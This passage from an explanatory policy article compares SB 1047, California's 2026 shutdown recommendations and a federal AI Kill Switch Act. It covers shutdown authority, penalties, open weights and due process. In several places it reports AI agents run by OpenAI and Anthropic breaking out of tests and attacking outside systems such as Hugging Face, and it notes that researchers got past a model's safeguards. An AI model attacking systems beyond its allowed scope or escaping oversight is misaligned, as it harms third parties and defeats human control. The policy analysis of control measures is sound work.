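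The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. According to TechRepublic, the published draft would also require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to preserve model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did). Preserving the weights would let investigators study a model that had misbehaved. In 2024, Anthropic suggested something similar as an alternative to court-ordered deletion.

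TechRepublic also found a gap in the bill's definition of an emergency, which generally excludes incidents during red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so that incident, which helped prompt the bill, might not have justified a shutdown order under it.

An exception for testing has a reasonable purpose. Testers provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and a company might test less if every alarming result could lead to a federal order. But that reason applies only while the behaviour stays inside the test environment. The drafters could keep the exception but end it once a system affects computers outside the test. SB 1047's exemption for "reasonable evaluation" had a similar weakness.

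AI safety advocacy groups supported the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act guarantees this.

### The three texts compared

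The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047 with the two proposals of 2026 as their sponsors and the press have described them.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | California recommendations (November 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of large AI systems | Developers of the most powerful systems, as defined by CISA |
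| Which copies | The training run and all copies the developer controls | The company's models | The systems that CISA's rules cover |
| Who decides on a shutdown | The developer, or a court | The developer, or the state in an emergency | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Proof of the capability | Yearly signed statement and yearly outside audit | Demonstration, with independent verification | None reported |
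| Appeal | Not needed, because only a court could compel a shutdown | No special procedure reported | No special procedure reported |
| Penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, and only after harm or an imminent threat | None reported | Up to $2 million a day without the capability, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order |
| Open weights | Copies that others have downloaded are exempt | No rule reported | No rule reported |

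The federal bill would let CISA decide which companies are covered, whereas SB 1047 set thresholds that a company could check in advance. Newsom objected to those thresholds because he thought size was a poor guide to danger. CISA could choose a better test, and Roll Call reports that it would have to consider which models could advance AI capabilities in national security. But until CISA finished its rules, a company could not be sure whether it had to build a shutdown capability, and writing federal rules often takes more than a year.

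The federal penalties would also be much heavier. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and never builds a way to stop every copy. Under SB 1047, it would have owed nothing until the missing capability contributed to harm or an imminent threat, and then at most $20 million for a first violation. Under the federal bill, it could owe $20 million after ten days without the capability and $730 million after a year. It could owe another $20 million for ignoring a shutdown order for a single day. A daily penalty would give a company a financial reason to prepare for an emergency even if it never expected one.

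Open weights could cause the same dispute as in 2024. Lieu describes the federal duty as maintaining the ability to shut systems down, without limiting it to copies that the developer controls. Without that limit, the rules could effectively ban publishing the weights of covered models, as critics said of SB 1047's spring text. CISA or Congress could adopt the Assembly's solution, the words "controlled by a developer".

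That limit would again leave downloaded copies running. The 2026 incidents do not show how serious this gap is, because the reported attacks came from agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves.

### Objections to state-ordered shutdown

Frazier and Klaassen object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The criticism is fair, although it applies differently to each proposal.

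The federal bill is clearest about who decides, since it names a cabinet secretary. Newsom's office refers only to "the state", which could mean the governor, the Attorney General or the head of the Office of Emergency Services. These officials have different expertise and could act at different speeds. California's proposal is more specific than the federal bill about when a shutdown is justified, at least in Saxena's account, because it requires both an imminent danger and a failure by the developer to contain it.

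The scope of a shutdown is the least settled point in both the 2024 clause and the 2026 proposals. The Legislature changed SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown three times in 2024 and still left doubts about licensed and fine-tuned copies. Those doubts mattered little while developers decided for themselves what to stop, but they would be serious for a company facing penalties of $20 million a day for incomplete compliance. An order that names the model, the services and the deadline would remove most of them.

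#### Acting before a court has reviewed the order

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge before forcing a shutdown. Under a power to order an immediate shutdown, the company would have to shut down before it could contest the order.

Hospitals, banks and software companies could lose a service they rely on if an official misread an incident report and ordered a shutdown. An official might also use the power against a company that had criticised the government. The federal bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but both serve the same president, and the bill gives neither a veto.

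In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls within weeks. The episode supports arguments both for and against a shutdown statute. The order had much wider effects than its terms required, but it also showed that the federal government could already force a model off the market, using a law that Congress had not written for AI emergencies. A dedicated statute could at least set conditions and limits.

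American law sometimes allows the government to act first and hold a hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city destroy food it considered unfit to eat without first giving the owner a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that lets inspectors immediately halt mining that endangers the public, partly because the mine's operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A shutdown power with a fast hearing would have a good chance of surviving a similar due process challenge. A company could probably also ask a court to suspend a shutdown order under ordinary administrative law, but that takes time, and heavy daily penalties would discourage the company from waiting for a ruling before complying.

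It is harder to say whether officials need to act before a court does. An agent that has broken out of a test may do its damage in minutes, and the developer will nearly always know first. A developer willing to act will stop the model before an official can write an order. The order matters when the developer refuses, and a refusal usually means a dispute that lasts for hours or days. Judges can issue temporary restraining orders the same day they are requested, so skipping the court might save only a few hours.

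Those hours could still matter if the danger were serious enough. A judge might also hesitate to shut down a major service based on technical evidence that the company disputes. One compromise would let an order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. This would allow fast action in an emergency and limit the harm from a mistaken order.

#### When the developer cannot stop the model

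If a developer has lost control of a copy of its model, a shutdown order would have to go to someone else, most likely the company whose machines are running it. SB 1047 took a similar approach by giving operators of computing clusters a shutdown duty. The reported duties in both 2026 proposals fall on developers.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers how a kill switch could work at each layer of the AI stack, the series of technologies that an AI system depends on. It compares kill switches with the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when hazardous conditions appear.

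The 2024 clause and both 2026 proposals rely on a person to decide on a shutdown, whereas an industrial safety system typically shuts a process down automatically when a sensor reading passes a set limit. Relying on a person is understandable, since there is no agreed way to measure when an AI agent has become dangerous, and an automatic switch that cut off a widely used model by mistake would do serious damage. An automatic stop is more practical in test environments, where a developer could halt any agent that contacts an address outside the test, and a false alarm would only delay an experiment. Such a stop would be more useful than a government order against an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

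#### The effect on incident reports

A company that expects a shutdown order may be slower to report that it has lost control of a model. This is a problem because officials would depend largely on what developers told them. The November recommendations would partly address it. A 48-hour deadline would leave less time to decide whether to stay silent, on-site verifiers might notice an incident themselves, and wider whistleblower protection would encourage staff to speak up. California could also reduce the fear of reporting by ordering a shutdown only when containment has failed. A company that reported an incident and quickly contained it would then have little to lose.

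A separate concern is one state's power over a national service, since an order to a San Francisco company could cut off users in Texas and Ireland. SB 1047 had the same geographic reach, but its shutdowns would mostly have been the developer's own choice. Newsom responded by inviting Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He also argued that California had to act because the federal government had not.

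### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena reported. Members of the newly elected Legislature could first introduce new bills when it returned on 7 December, so as of 5 December the recommendations had not yet been introduced as a bill.

The timetable was tight. California's constitution prevents a committee from hearing a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house's members vote to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on 7 December could not be heard until 7 January, after Newsom had left office. The rule applies only to regular sessions, which may be one reason Newsom in September raised the possibility of a special session.

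If the Legislature does not finish in time, the decision will pass to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. According to Lost Coast Outpost, he promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That wording commits him to a shutdown power but leaves open whether a court must approve its use.

AI companies had not united against the recommendations as many had against SB 1047. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar was one of the three experts Newsom appointed on the day of the 2024 veto. In the week the recommendations came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI under existing law to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents.

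The federal bill had not passed by late November. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. The bill would also need either the signature of President Trump, who had dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy", or enough votes in both houses to override a veto.
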